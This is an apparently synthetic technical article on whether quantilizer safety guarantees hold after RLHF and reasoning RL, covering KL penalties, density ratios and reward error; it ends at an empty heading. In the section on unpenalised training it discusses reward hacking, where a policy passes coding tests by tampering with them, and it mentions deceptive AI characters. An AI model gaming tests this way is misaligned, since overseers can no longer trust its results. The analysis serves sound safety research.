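# Do quantilizer guarantees survive post-training? How RLHF and reasoning RL move a language model's distribution away from human text

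## What does a quantilizer guarantee, and why does the guarantee depend on human behaviour?

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an AI system that limits the harm of optimisation. It picks at random among the better options that people might plausibly have taken, instead of searching for the single best one. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in 2015 and wrote it up for a workshop on AI, ethics and society in 2016. The design is meant to address a long-standing problem. When a designer's stated goal leaves out something that matters, a system that pursues the goal hard enough finds a solution in which the omission is disastrous. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, gives the example of a system that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

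LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* treats the quantilizer more as a theoretical tool than as a design to build. Language models make it seem more practical to build, because a model trained on human text is already a distribution over things people might write, which is what Taylor's design most needs. But the models in use have gone through further training that changes this distribution, and whether the quantilizer's guarantee still holds depends on its exact terms.

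### Language models as distributions over texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these probabilities for each of its tokens. So for any prompt, the model defines a distribution over complete replies, and it generates a reply by drawing one from that distribution. When the replies count as actions, such as advice, code or commands to a machine, the distribution is usually called a policy.

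Developers make a base model by training a network only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Given the opening of a letter, a base model continues it roughly as such letters tend to continue, and it produces rude, mistaken and dull letters about as often as they usually occur.

Post-training is everything developers do to the model after this stage. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token prediction on a smaller set of model answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to these judgements. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of replies that score well. The objective usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as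 the language model diverges from a fixed model, typically the one RLHF started from.

Reasoning RL replaces the reward model with a program that checks solutions. The language model receives a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a coding task with tests, and writes out its working and a solution. Training then makes the texts that ended in a correct solution more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No person judges the working, so the reward does not depend on whether it resembles human writing.

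### Density ratio and KL divergence

Two common measures of how far a new policy has moved from a reference distribution can give very different results. The density ratio of an output is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference distribution. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

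A trading assistant might have only two possible replies, a cautious plan and a reckless one. If the reference distribution gives them 99% and 1%, and the new policy gives them 90% and 10%, the reckless plan has a density ratio of 10. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. If the reckless plan instead rises from one in a million to 1%, its density ratio is 10,000, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.08 nats. KL divergence is an average over the new policy's outputs, so an output that stays fairly rare contributes little to it, even if that output has become much more likely. The quantilizer guarantee requires a bound on the largest density ratio, which a small KL divergence does not provide.

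### The bound and its proof

A quantilizer uses a reference distribution γ, a utility function U and a parameter q. In the usual version, γ weights actions by how likely a person is to take them. U is the goal as the designer managed to write it down. The quantilizer ranks the actions by U, keeps the best ones until they hold a share q of the probability in γ, and samples from γ within that set. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore samples from the top tenth of γ's probability. At q = 1 it imitates γ, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a maximiser limited to actions that have some probability under γ.

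Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let γ be the base distribution. Q(a) is zero for actions below the cut and γ(a)/q for actions above it, where dividing by q makes the retained probabilities sum to one. An action that straddles the cut gets the remaining probability, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this is also at most γ(a)/q. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ.

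Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, the harm in it that U fails to count, and assume that cost is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ Σ (γ(a)/q)·c(a) = E_γ[c] / q.

The middle step replaces each Q(a) with a value at least as large. Since no c(a) is negative, this cannot lower the sum. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times that of acting on γ directly, and for a 0.01-quantilizer it is at most 100 times. The argument uses U only to rank actions, so the bound holds however wrong U is.

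Suppose that once in a million decisions, human traders choose a plan that crashes the market, and that crashing the market is very profitable according to U. A maximiser takes such a plan every time. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer takes one with probability at most 100 × 1/1,000,000, or one in ten thousand. The probability is that high only if all the crashing plans rank in the top 1%, and it is zero if none of them do.

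The same inequality also limits how often a quantilizer succeeds. If people find a brilliant and harmless plan once in a million decisions, the quantilizer finds it at most once in ten thousand. The forum post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of an AI that can solve a Sudoku by its own methods but not by human ones. If the AI trains a model to imitate how humans solve the puzzle, that model will usually fail to fill in the grid. A quantilizer over that model will usually fail too, unless q is tiny.

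### Why no other rule does better on these terms

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is optimal when the designer knows only the expected cost under γ and wants a limit on expected cost that holds for any cost function with that expectation. In that case, no other rule gets more expected utility for the same worst-case expected cost.

In the proof, an adversary picks the cost function after seeing the rule. If the rule makes some action t times as likely as γ does, the adversary can assign all the cost to that action, which makes the rule's expected cost t times that of γ. The worst-case ratio of expected costs therefore equals the largest ratio between an action's probability under the rule and its probability under γ. To stay within 1/q times the expected cost of γ against every adversary, a rule must keep all these density ratios at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the most expected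 utility within that limit by giving the highest-ranked actions 1/q times their probability under γ and the rest zero probability.

If a rule ever takes an action with zero probability under γ, its expected cost has no bound, because the adversary can assign unlimited cost to that action without changing the expected cost under γ. Carey points out that this problem affects a popular family of methods, which pick the one action with the best weighted sum of reward and resemblance to demonstrations. When actions vary continuously, each individual action has probability zero, so a rule that settles on one has no bound. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that an agent that maximises its score minus a penalty on the logarithm of the largest density ratio is a quantilizer, whereas a penalty on KL divergence yields an exponential reweighting of γ.

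The theorem holds for a designer who knows almost nothing about how much harm each plan would do. A designer who knows which plans crash markets will do better than a quantilizer by forbidding them.

### Two premises, and where people come in

The guarantee depends on a bound on the policy's density ratio relative to γ, and on γ itself having low expected cost. The bound follows from the definition of a quantilizer, but for a policy produced another way, such as by RLHF, someone has to derive or measure it. In both cases, the low expected cost of γ has to be established empirically rather than by proof. If γ were the behaviour of arsonists, for example, a 0.01-quantilizer would be guaranteed only to cause no more than 100 times the expected damage that arsonists cause.

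Human behaviour is the reason for believing that γ has low expected hidden loss. Carey compares the demonstrator to a good teacher, who may forget to mention a requirement but will normally respect it in practice, so the demonstrations reflect requirements that the instructions omit. Formally, Carey assumes that the expected hidden loss under the demonstrations is at most k. For example, the trader who never thought to write "do not crash the market" into U still usually avoids crashing it. MIRI gives a medical example. If people very rarely try to lower cancer rates by causing some other terminal illness, a quantilizer over human plans for curing cancer will rarely do so either, even where U would favour it.

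*Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, grants the appeal of the approach: if only one apple in a heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe. It then asks where a trusted distribution would come from, how anyone would estimate its expected error, and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. These questions are hard even for ordinary human conduct. To be 95% confident that disasters occur less than once in a million actions, an observer needs about three million actions without one. And q cannot be set sensibly without knowing the expected error, as an invented example shows. In this example, average utility is 10 under γ and higher in the top slices, and the guaranteed result is average utility minus k/q.

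| q | Average utility | Guaranteed result if k = 0.01 | Guaranteed result if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.99 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 19.9 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 25 | 24 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 18 | −72 |

With k = 0.01, the best of these settings is q = 0.01. If the true k is ten times larger, the same setting guarantees less, and the next setting in the table has a strongly negative guarantee. Average utility improves all the way down the table, and it is the only column the designer can observe before something goes wrong. *Embedded Agency* makes the same criticism of quantilization in general terms, saying that the designer can adjust a parameter that seems to improve performance while it raises risk, up to a failure that may be sudden.

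Whether a quantilizer would delegate to a maximiser also depends on γ. An agent that aims only for a good-enough result might get it by building a maximiser. MIRI replies that a quantilizer avoids this if handing decisions to a maximiser is a bizarre thing to do under γ. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds other agents. These claims can both be right, because the protection is only as strong as such delegation is rare in human behaviour. Programmers now routinely write and run optimisers.

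### When cost can be negative

Taylor's proof requires cost to be non-negative, which means that no action can be better than U indicates. Without this condition, the bound can fail with only two actions. Suppose γ chooses each half the time, and one has a hidden cost of 100 while the other has a hidden benefit of 100. The expected cost under γ is zero because the benefit offsets the harm. If U ranks the harmful action higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it and incurs a cost of 100, even though the formula gives a bound of twice zero.

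Carey works out how much of the guarantee remains as this assumption weakens. If hidden benefits never exceed some amount B, adding B to every cost makes all costs non-negative again, and the same proof gives an expected cost of at most k/q + B(1 − q)/q. With q = 0.01, each unit of possible hidden benefit adds 99 units to the bound, so the guarantee is weak unless B is small. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either pure maximisation or pure imitation has a better worst case than any quantilizer between them. If neither has a limit, only imitation keeps any guarantee.

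This matters when human behaviour is the reference, because much of what people do has benefits that nobody writes down. For example, traders gossip, hesitate and call a colleague before placing a large order. If those habits prevent crashes, ranking actions by profit may select against them.

Carey also ran experiments in three simulated tasks where the system's reward differed from the true objective. In an adapted version of Mountain Car, the reward was how far right a car had moved, while the true score penalised each step taken to reach the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was rewarded for leaning forward, though the aim was to travel and stay upright. In Video Pinball, the reward was the game's own score, but players could inflate it by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as a hidden loss. The demonstrations were recordings of human play, ranging in number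 from 380 games of Video Pinball to 3,835 runs of Hopper.

Reinforcement learning exploited the stated reward in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat reinforcement learning in all three. The 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but larger values of q brought little improvement there, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too generous. Pinball was also the only task in which the hidden reward had an upper limit and the theorem applied. Carey notes two ways the experiments departed from the theory. The quantilizers learned from a sample of human play rather than the distribution behind it, and the networks only approximated the selected slice. These are small tests, with five training runs per setting, but they give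 no reason to expect that a correct bound makes a quantilizer more useful than a good imitator.

### Repeated decisions

The ceiling of 1/q applies to one draw. If a system quantilizes T times in a row, the density ratios of the steps multiply, and a sequence of actions can become up to (1/q)^T times likelier than under γ. For example, a scheme to crash a market might take six moves, each of which one trader in ten would make at that point. The whole scheme then has a probability of one in a million under γ. If each move is the top-ranked tenth at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer carries out the scheme with certainty, while making only moves that a tenth of traders would make. MIRI says Taylor demonstrated that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in situations where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

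The amount of this compounding depends on the kind of harm. If the decisions are unrelated and their harms simply add up, the total is still at most 1/q times the total under γ. The factor of (1/q)^T arises only when several steps jointly cause a harm. Even when decisions are unrelated, the chance of at least one disaster grows with the number of decisions. If a system has a one in ten thousand chance of disaster per use, ten thousand uses give about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. For human traders, with their rate of one in a million, the chance is about 1%.

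One remedy is to treat a whole course of action as a single choice and quantilize once. Carey does this in the experiments, where an "action" is an entire way of playing the game. The limit of 1/q then covers all the steps together. An overall ratio of 100, spread evenly over 100 steps, leaves each step a ratio of about 1.047, which is like discarding the worst 4.5% of the options each time. Spread over a reply of 1,000 tokens, it leaves an increase of less than half a percent per token. The bound therefore has to apply to complete texts for a language model, and to the complete run for a system that acts on a computer for hours.

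### A text-trained model as the reference

Nobody can write down the distribution of what people would do. Taylor's paper considered learning it from examples of human action, and Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, applied this idea to language models. He proposed training a model on human text and giving it a prompt in which a good person who wants to accomplish some task is about to describe how. The system then draws n continuations, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. A text can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so its probability of being returned is at most n times its probability under the model, and n plays the role of 1/q.

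Jermyn was not enthusiastic about the result. With a single draw, the system is about as safe and as capable as a random good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world and just as unlikely to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under γ. Prompting for an extremely capable person makes the system more capable, but it also raises the odds of harmful outcomes, such as a well-meaning biologist inventing something that makes engineered pandemics easier. The theory supports this concern. A prompt that narrows the imagined authors to one in a thousand can multiply the probability of a text by up to a thousand before quantilizing, and taking the best of 100 draws can multiply it by up to 100 again.

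Jermyn also thought the method takes a lot of computation for what it delivers. Selecting the best hundredth of the outputs provides fewer than seven bits of optimisation and takes about a hundred samples, and he suspected that the computation would be better used on a larger model with longer training. Taylor's paper contains a variant, targeted-impact quantilization, meant to gain more of the benefits of maximisation without a proportional rise in cost. Jermyn wrote that he could not follow the argument for it and that it seemed to produce the same algorithm.

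Jermyn's most serious worry was that the rarer samples might not imitate real people. A model of human text can write as a biologist alive today. Less likely samples may come from a biologist more gifted than any who has lived, the same biologist on the best day of a career, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn expected such non-human characters to appear more often as samples became less likely, and had no method for keeping them out. This problem is in γ rather than in the density ratio. The ceiling still holds relative to the model, but the model can write as characters who aren't people, which is a separate problem from any error in how it imitates people.

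In a reply to the post, one commenter said that the guarantee disappears unless the hidden cost of each action has an upper limit. Jermyn agreed and doubted that there were useful limits. The theorem requires only a finite expected cost under γ, which is a weaker condition, but the commenter's concern is valid in practice. An action with a probability of one in a billion and a cost of a trillion adds 1,000 to the expected cost, yet a million observations of human behaviour would probably not include it.

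Another commenter suggested training the model on its own outputs, so that the quality of the biology it produces rises gradually and nobody has to ask directly for a superhuman biologist. Jermyn agreed that a gradual path might avoid a sudden switch to an AI character, but thought it quite plausible that a continuous path leads from the median human to a very dangerous model. The increases in a text's probability can also compound over these rounds, as they do over repeated decisions. If three rounds each keep only the best tenth of outputs, a text can become a thousand times likelier than it was under the original γ.

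Another reply accepted the trade-off between power and safety but denied that it was the main issue. On this view, quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems with no generative model behind them when the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering. The greater danger is that the training distribution was never safe. The arithmetic of Jermyn's own worry supports this view. If one in ten thousand of the model's texts comes from a deceptive character, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise that share to at most one in a hundred, but if the share starts at one in a hundred, the bound allows every output to come from such a character.

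## Is a post-trained model a quantilizer over its base model?

In post-training, developers optimise a model for an objective instead of ranking replies and discarding the worst, so any ceiling on the model's density ratios must follow from the objective. The objective is usually a reward minus a KL penalty, and the exact formula for the policy that maximises it gives the density ratios. With a pass/fail reward and a very small penalty, that policy is exactly a quantilizer over the base model, but fairly small departures from this case remove the ceiling.

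### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let γ(y) be the base model's probability of writing a reply y, r(y) the reward for that reply, and β the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖γ),

where KL(π‖γ) is the KL divergence of the new policy from the base model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used this objective to train a version of GPT-2 on human judgements. They wanted the penalty to keep the replies varied, and to keep the model among texts where the reward model was still accurate. In their story-writing tasks it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the human judges looked only at style.

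To find the best policy, multiply each base probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

π*(y) = γ(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ γ(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·ln(π*(y)/γ(y)) + β·ln Z. Putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the proof in this form.

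Suppose a trading assistant chooses among a cautious, a bold and a reckless plan. The base model gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 0.5. Under the exponential formula, the new policy's probabilities are 42.6%, 31.5% and 25.9%, which makes the reckless plan about 26 times as likely as before. If the reward model mistakenly scores the reckless plan 4 instead of 2, its probability rises to 95%. A quantilizer would act the same way in both cases because its choice depends only on the ranking of the plans, which the error leaves unchanged, while the exponential formula also depends on the size of the error.

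If rewards stay within a fixed range, there is still a ceiling on how many times likelier any reply can become. When the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, that ceiling is exp(R/β), because Z is at least exp(r_min/β), where r_min is the lowest possible reward. With R = 1, the ceiling is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but above 10^43 at β = 0.01, which is too high to offer any protection.

### The Bayesian reading

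Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the weight of evidence for each text y, and π* is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the evidence rules out some texts and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The paper's example is a dialogue system that must never curse, where conditioning removes every text that contains a curse. If 98% of the base model's probability is on texts without curses, the posterior is a 0.98-quantilizer, and no text becomes more than about 1.02 times as likely as it was under the base model.

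The reading explains why the penalty preserves variety. With reward alone, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring texts, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is. Variety matters for the quantilizer guarantee because a policy that spreads its probability over many replies, in roughly their original proportions, cannot have made any one of them vastly more likely.

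The posterior π* can still be unsafe. If the reward model overrates reckless plans, π* is a correct update on false evidence. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target distribution from training a model to match it, and either step can go wrong. The formula describes only the target, so any ceiling derived from it applies to a real model only to the extent that training reaches the target.

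### Pass/fail rewards

In reasoning RL, the reward is usually 1 for a correct reply and 0 for an incorrect one. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a problem correctly. Then Z = p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p, and every correct reply has the same density ratio, e^(1/β)/Z. As β approaches zero, this ratio rises towards 1/p, and the probability of every incorrect reply falls towards zero. Dymetman calls this limit, which is the base model conditioned on success, the filtered model.

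The filtered model is a quantilizer with q = p. If U is 1 for correct replies and 0 for the rest, the correct replies make up exactly the top share p of the base model's probability, and a quantilizer samples from them in proportion to γ. The filtered model's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/p times the base model's.

At any β above zero, the policy still makes some mistakes. *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026) gives their total probability as (1 − p)/(p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p). If the base model solves a problem 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the best policy solves it 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and 99.6% at β = 0.1. The density ratios of the correct replies are 2.7, 60 and 99.6, all below the limit of 1/p = 100. A quantilizer with q = 1/60 would also solve the problem 60% of the time, with a largest ratio of 60, and would differ from the β = 0.2 policy only in which wrong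 replies make up the other 40%.

The designer of an ordinary quantilizer picks q, but here the base model's success rate on each problem sets it. On a problem that the base model solves half the time, the ceiling is 2, and on one that it solves once in 10,000 attempts, the ceiling is 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the hardest problems, the ones developers most want RL to solve. To keep the ceiling from exceeding 100 on any problem, a developer would have to leave out every problem that the base model solves less than 1% of the time.

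### Without a penalty

With β = 0, the objective is just the probability of success. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that any distribution over correct replies is then optimal, whether it spreads evenly over all of them or always gives the same one. The density ratio therefore has no upper bound, because that one reply can be arbitrarily improbable under γ.

Suppose the base model passes the automatic tests for a coding task honestly 1% of the time, and passes by tampering with the tests once in a million attempts. The filtered model tampers about once in 10,000 attempts. With no penalty, a policy that always passes by tampering earns the same reward as one that always passes honestly, and its density ratio relative to the base model is a million.

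The objective permits this outcome but does not require it. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) notes that reward alone does not imply that every training method ends on a single answer, so the result depends on how training proceeds. In a simplified model in which each reply has its own adjustable score, a training step raises the score of each rewarded reply in proportion to its current probability, which widens the gap between common and rare ones. That favours honest solutions if they are individually common. But if the honest 1% is spread over a billion different programs and the tampering is always the same short text, the tampering text starts out 100,000 times as likely as any single honest program, and its lead grows. Real networks share what they learn between similar texts, which helps the honest programs, but the theory does not settle how much, so that has to be measured.

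### When the network cannot reach the target

A small penalty can also fail because a network with limited capacity may not be able to represent the filtered model. It then settles on the best policy it can represent, and Dymetman argues that lowering β pushes that policy towards a few correct replies. In a toy case with five possible replies, the base model gives the three correct ones probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. Its success rate is 50%, so the ceiling for the filtered model is 2.

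This example compares two imperfect policies. The first succeeds 93% of the time, keeps the correct replies in nearly their original proportions, and stays within the density-ratio ceiling of 2. The second succeeds 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one correct reply, so its largest density ratio is 0.88/0.18, or about 4.9. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher because its extra five percentage points of success outweigh its larger penalty.

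*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that if the best strategy, meaning a general approach to a problem, beats the next one by a large enough multiple of β, the optimum under a KL penalty puts almost all its probability on that strategy. Suppose one approach works 90% of the time and another 80%, and training can change only how often the model chooses each. At β = 0.01, the odds in favour of the better approach rise by a factor of e^10, about 22,000. If the network could instead pick out the successful attempts within each approach, the filtered model would raise those odds by a factor of only 90/80, or 1.125.

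### A KL limit and a quantilizer compared

Often the only thing known about a trained model is its KL divergence from the reference. Let A be a harmful event that has probability p under γ, and let P be its probability under the new policy. Lumping all replies into "in A" and "not in A" cannot increase the KL divergence, so

KL(π‖γ) ≥ P·ln(P/p) + (1 − P)·ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals P·ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P. That entropy is at most ln 2. If the KL divergence is at most D, then

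P ≤ (D + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

This bound depends on the reference probability only through its logarithm, so making the event a thousand times rarer under γ, from one in a million to one in a billion, lowers it by only a third.

A quantilizer has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/q), as long as no action straddles the cut, so a KL of 10 nats corresponds to a ceiling of e^10, or about 22,000. For an event with a reference probability of one in a million, solving the first inequality exactly gives these worst cases:

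| KL divergence (nats) | Quantilizer | Any policy within the KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00011% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.00027% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 41% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 76% |

A policy can attain the figures in the last column by raising A to the listed probability while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs within A, and of those outside it, unchanged. Ten nats is not much for a long text, averaging 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at 8 nats for continuations of only 24 tokens. That limit alone would let a one-in-a-million continuation appear about 63% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a quantilizer with the same KL. Their reward measured whether a review sounded positive, so nothing pushed the model towards a particular disaster. But that reassurance depends on knowing the reward,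 which a quantilizer's guarantee does not require.

Best-of-n sampling, Jermyn's method of drawing n replies and returning the highest-scoring one, keeps the density ratio at or below n. If there are no ties, its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is the average logarithm of the density n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the base model's probability that ranks below the returned reply. A KL of 10 nats therefore corresponds to about 60,000 draws, and the one-in-a-million event appears in at most 5.8% of the replies. That is higher than the quantilizer's 2.2% but far below 76%. However, a network trained to imitate best-of-n replies is not guaranteed to keep the density ratio below n, even though the sampling procedure it imitates does.

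### Reward errors with heavy tails

The exponential formula assumes that Z is finite, which may not hold when the reward is unbounded. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what a KL penalty does in that case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They treat the reward U as the sum of the true utility V and an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for financial returns. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target average reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit.

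The proof builds such a policy by raising the probability of rewards above some threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. For example, suppose rewards above t have probability t^−3 under γ. If t is one million, that probability is 10^−18. Raising it to 10^−4 adds at least 100 to the average reward for a KL divergence of about 0.003 nats. These replies become 10^14 times more likely, so a quantilizer's ceiling on that ratio would rule out this policy.

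The failure in the theorem is a loss of benefit. If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to γ must have nearly the same average utility as γ, so the enormous reward brings no real improvement. The failure becomes a safety failure only if the hidden harm is not limited in the same way, which is the case the quantilizer theorem was meant to cover.

If the error X and the true utility V are light-tailed and independent, V has no upper limit, and the reward has a continuous distribution, then the true utility of the best policy instead grows without bound as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, and they give an example in which the result fails without it. In their example, V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is zero except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a variance of 4. The error is light-tailed and averages zero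 at every level of V. Yet the very highest rewards come from mediocre replies with large positive errors, so the average utility among them falls back to zero, the base model's average.

Quantilizers share this weakness. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among actions whose reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of these actions returns to the base level as the threshold rises. At a fixed q, expected cost is still at most 1/q times its base level, but lowering q loosens this limit and eventually brings no gain in average utility.

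It is unclear how common heavy-tailed errors are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so the KL penalty would outweigh the gain. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models are old and small by current standards.

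Pass/fail training avoids the heavy-tailed failure because its reward is bounded. But bounding the reward has a drawback when the real stakes are unbounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with a clipped profit signal has no reason to account for huge gains or losses.

### The chi-squared alternative

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose penalising the chi-squared divergence, χ², instead of KL divergence. χ² is the average density ratio over the new policy's outputs, minus one. A reply that has become a million times more likely counts as 13.8 in the KL average and as a million in the χ² average.

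Their theorem rests on an assumption about the stated reward, or proxy. Under the base policy, the proxy must have a positive correlation ρ with the true reward. The new policy must also take no action that the base policy never takes. Measuring each gain over the base policy in standard deviations, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

A quantilizer has a χ² of 1/q − 1, so the theorem applies to it directly. Suppose proxy scores follow a normal distribution and ρ is 0.8. Keeping the top half of actions by proxy score raises the proxy by about 0.80 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a true gain of about 0.25. Keeping the top tenth raises the proxy by 1.76, but the guaranteed true gain falls slightly below zero. A designer who knows ρ can use this bound to decide when to stop optimizing. To make the same decision with Taylor's theorem, the designer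 would need an estimate of the expected hidden cost.

The result also holds if some hidden costs are negative. But applying it requires a reliable estimate of ρ, which is hard to get when disasters are rare. A market-crashing plan that comes up once in a million decisions might greatly lower the correlation if its cost is large enough, but a sample of a few thousand decisions would almost certainly miss it.

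For a single harmful event, a limit on χ² divergence is stricter than a KL limit but looser than a ceiling on the probability ratio. If the event has probability p under the base model, the χ² limit allows a probability of at most p + √(χ²·p·(1 − p)). The quantilizer in the last row of the table has a χ² of about 22,000. Another policy with the same χ² could raise the probability of the one-in-a-million event to about 15%, compared with 76% for a policy that matches only the quantilizer's KL divergence.

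Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties with five training runs per setting. In their RLHF experiment, a larger reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. At the best settings, policies trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81 and those trained with the χ² penalty scored 16.94. That difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that χ² is better for RLHF, though the χ² runs varied less.

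Changing what the penalty measured had a larger effect in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. Penalising changes in the choice of dose at each moment did not improve on the base policy's score of about −73,000. Penalising changes in how often the policy reached each combination of patient state and dose raised the score to around −48,000, with either divergence. Small changes to each dose could add up to dangerous glucose levels. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes one reply, but Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ for models that use tools or hold long conversations.

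### What developers do with the penalty

Reasoning RL recipes differ in whether they use a KL penalty. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, includes one in its standard form. Dymetman cites two groups that argued in 2025 that the penalty is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning and should be dropped. One of them, Yu and colleagues, published the recipe DAPO. ProRL, a 2025 recipe from NVIDIA researchers, keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the fixed reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

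There are practical reasons for and against using a KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without one. With the penalty, the model keeps more of its diversity but becomes less accurate on the training tasks, and the penalty may hold back a weak base model too much. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a GRPO penalty of β = 0.04 delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

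The exact formula does not explain that loss of accuracy. At β = 0.04, e^(1/β) is about 7 × 10^10, so the ideal policy would almost always solve any problem that the base model solves even once in a million attempts. The loss therefore probably comes from limited training, limited network capacity or the way GRPO applies its penalty, rather than from a quantilizer-like guarantee.

Nobody can compute the KL divergence over all possible replies, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the effect of the KL penalty depends on where this estimate enters the calculation. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Adding it to the training loss instead gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty does not systematically pull the model towards the reference. When the researchers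 trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics this way, several runs became unstable.

GRPO adds a different estimate to the loss. Training with this estimate was stable in these experiments, but Shah and colleagues show that it does not optimise the intended objective. Averaging their formula for its gradient over the possible next tokens gives the gradient of KL(γ‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction, at that token. This divergence is an average over what the reference model would write, so it grows when the new policy makes common replies much less likely, but hardly at all when the policy makes a very rare one more likely. For a single choice, a limit of D nats in this direction lets an event rise to a probability of about 1 − e^−D, however rare it was. With D = 1, the probability can rise to about 63%, whether it started at one in a million or one in a trillion.

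A large KL(γ‖π) does not in itself break the quantilizer guarantee. *ARMOR* (2026) found that raising β reduced KL(π‖γ) much faster than KL(γ‖π), and interpreted this as a sign that models were losing useful lines of reasoning. But a quantilizer assigns zero probability to every action below its cut, which makes KL(γ‖π) infinite. The guarantee allows a policy to drop options, as long as it does not concentrate the freed probability on a few of those that remain.

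In RLHF, the fixed model is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, so even a perfectly enforced ceiling on how much likelier a reply can become would apply relative to that model, not the base model. If fine-tuning makes a reply 50 times likelier and RLHF then makes it another 100 times likelier, the reply is 5,000 times likelier than under the base model.

### Resetting the fixed model

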